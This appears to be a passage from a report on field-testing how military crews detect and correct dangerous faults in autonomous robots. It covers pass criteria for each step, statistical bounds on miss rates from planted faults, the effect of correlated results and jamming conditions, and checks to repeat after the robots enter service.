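| Notice | Time from the start of the fault until someone selects the robot or mentions the problem | Early enough to complete the other steps, for every dangerous fault |
| Understand | Answers when headquarters asks what is wrong and where the robot will be in two minutes | At least 9 out of 10 correct |
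| Decide | Recordings judged by experienced soldiers who do not know which crew they are watching | No order increases the danger, and no more than 1 halt in 10 is unnecessary |
| Take effect | The robot's own log | The robot is safe before the deadline |

Headquarters should ask its questions after the crew has acted or the deadline has passed, so that the questions don't reveal the fault. It should also ask about robots that are working properly, or the crew will learn that a question means a robot has a fault. Counting unnecessary halts matters because a crew that stopped every robot at the slightest doubt would catch every fault but finish little work.

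During the jamming, no order can take effect. The crew passes if the limits it set beforehand keep the robots safe, and if it warns any friendly troops nearby.

A crew could do reasonably well at each step and still fail too often. If it succeeds at each of the four steps 95 percent of the time, and the failures are unrelated, it completes all four only 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). The main criterion should therefore be the share of faults that the crew corrects before the deadline. Results for the separate steps help designers find what to fix.

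### Thirty out of thirty

Suppose the crews catch all 30 unannounced faults in a series of trials. If their true miss rate is p and the faults are independent trials, their chance of catching all 30 is (1 − p)³⁰. The upper limit on p, at 95 percent confidence, is the value that reduces this chance to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A crew that misses 9.5 percent of faults would still catch all 30 in one test series out of 20. If that crew met four dangerous faults on every mission, it would miss at least one on about a third of its missions. If a crew missed one of the 30 faults in the test, the upper limit on its miss rate would rise to about 15 percent.

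Ruling out lower miss rates takes many more faults:

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

At six faults a night, testers need ten nights to plant 59 faults and 50 nights to plant 299. They could plant more each night, but a crew that meets a fault every ten minutes will be looking for the next one, unlike a crew on a quiet patrol. It makes more sense to run most of the repeats in simulation and use the field trial to check whether crews miss more faults in the field.

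Treating the results as independent is optimistic, because a crew with a bad habit may miss the same kind of fault repeatedly. If three crews face ten faults each, even a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same crew makes the 30 faults equivalent to only about 16 independent ones. The upper limit on the miss rate then rises from 9.5 to about 17 percent.

Pooling results from different conditions can be more misleading. If only five of the 30 faults happened while the link was jammed and the crew caught all five, the upper limit on its miss rate during jamming is still 45 percent. Testers should decide which conditions matter most and plant enough faults under each one.

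### After the robots enter service

During the July exercise at Fort Irwin, the firm Anduril said its drone was connected to the Army's prototype command network. None of the soldiers interviewed for DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave desert* (2026) said the drones they were testing were on the network, and some did not know. Asking crews what their robots are connected to is an easy check that an army can repeat as crews and software change during a robot's service.

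Incident reports include only the faults that crews notice, so somebody else also has to review a random sample of recordings and robot logs. If reviewers check 59 randomly chosen hours of operation and find no faults that the crew missed, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of hours contain a missed fault that the review would have caught.

When a software update changes how robots move or when they send alerts, testers should repeat the simulation tests before units install it. If a crew corrects a dangerous fault late, its unit should run fewer robots or slow them down until investigators find the cause. Two retired Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, want brigades to train with large numbers of autonomous systems at their home bases, according to Military Times, so that the brigades find failures before going to the Army's combat training centres. Testers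 could also plant faults during that training and compare the results with those of tests run before the robots entered service.
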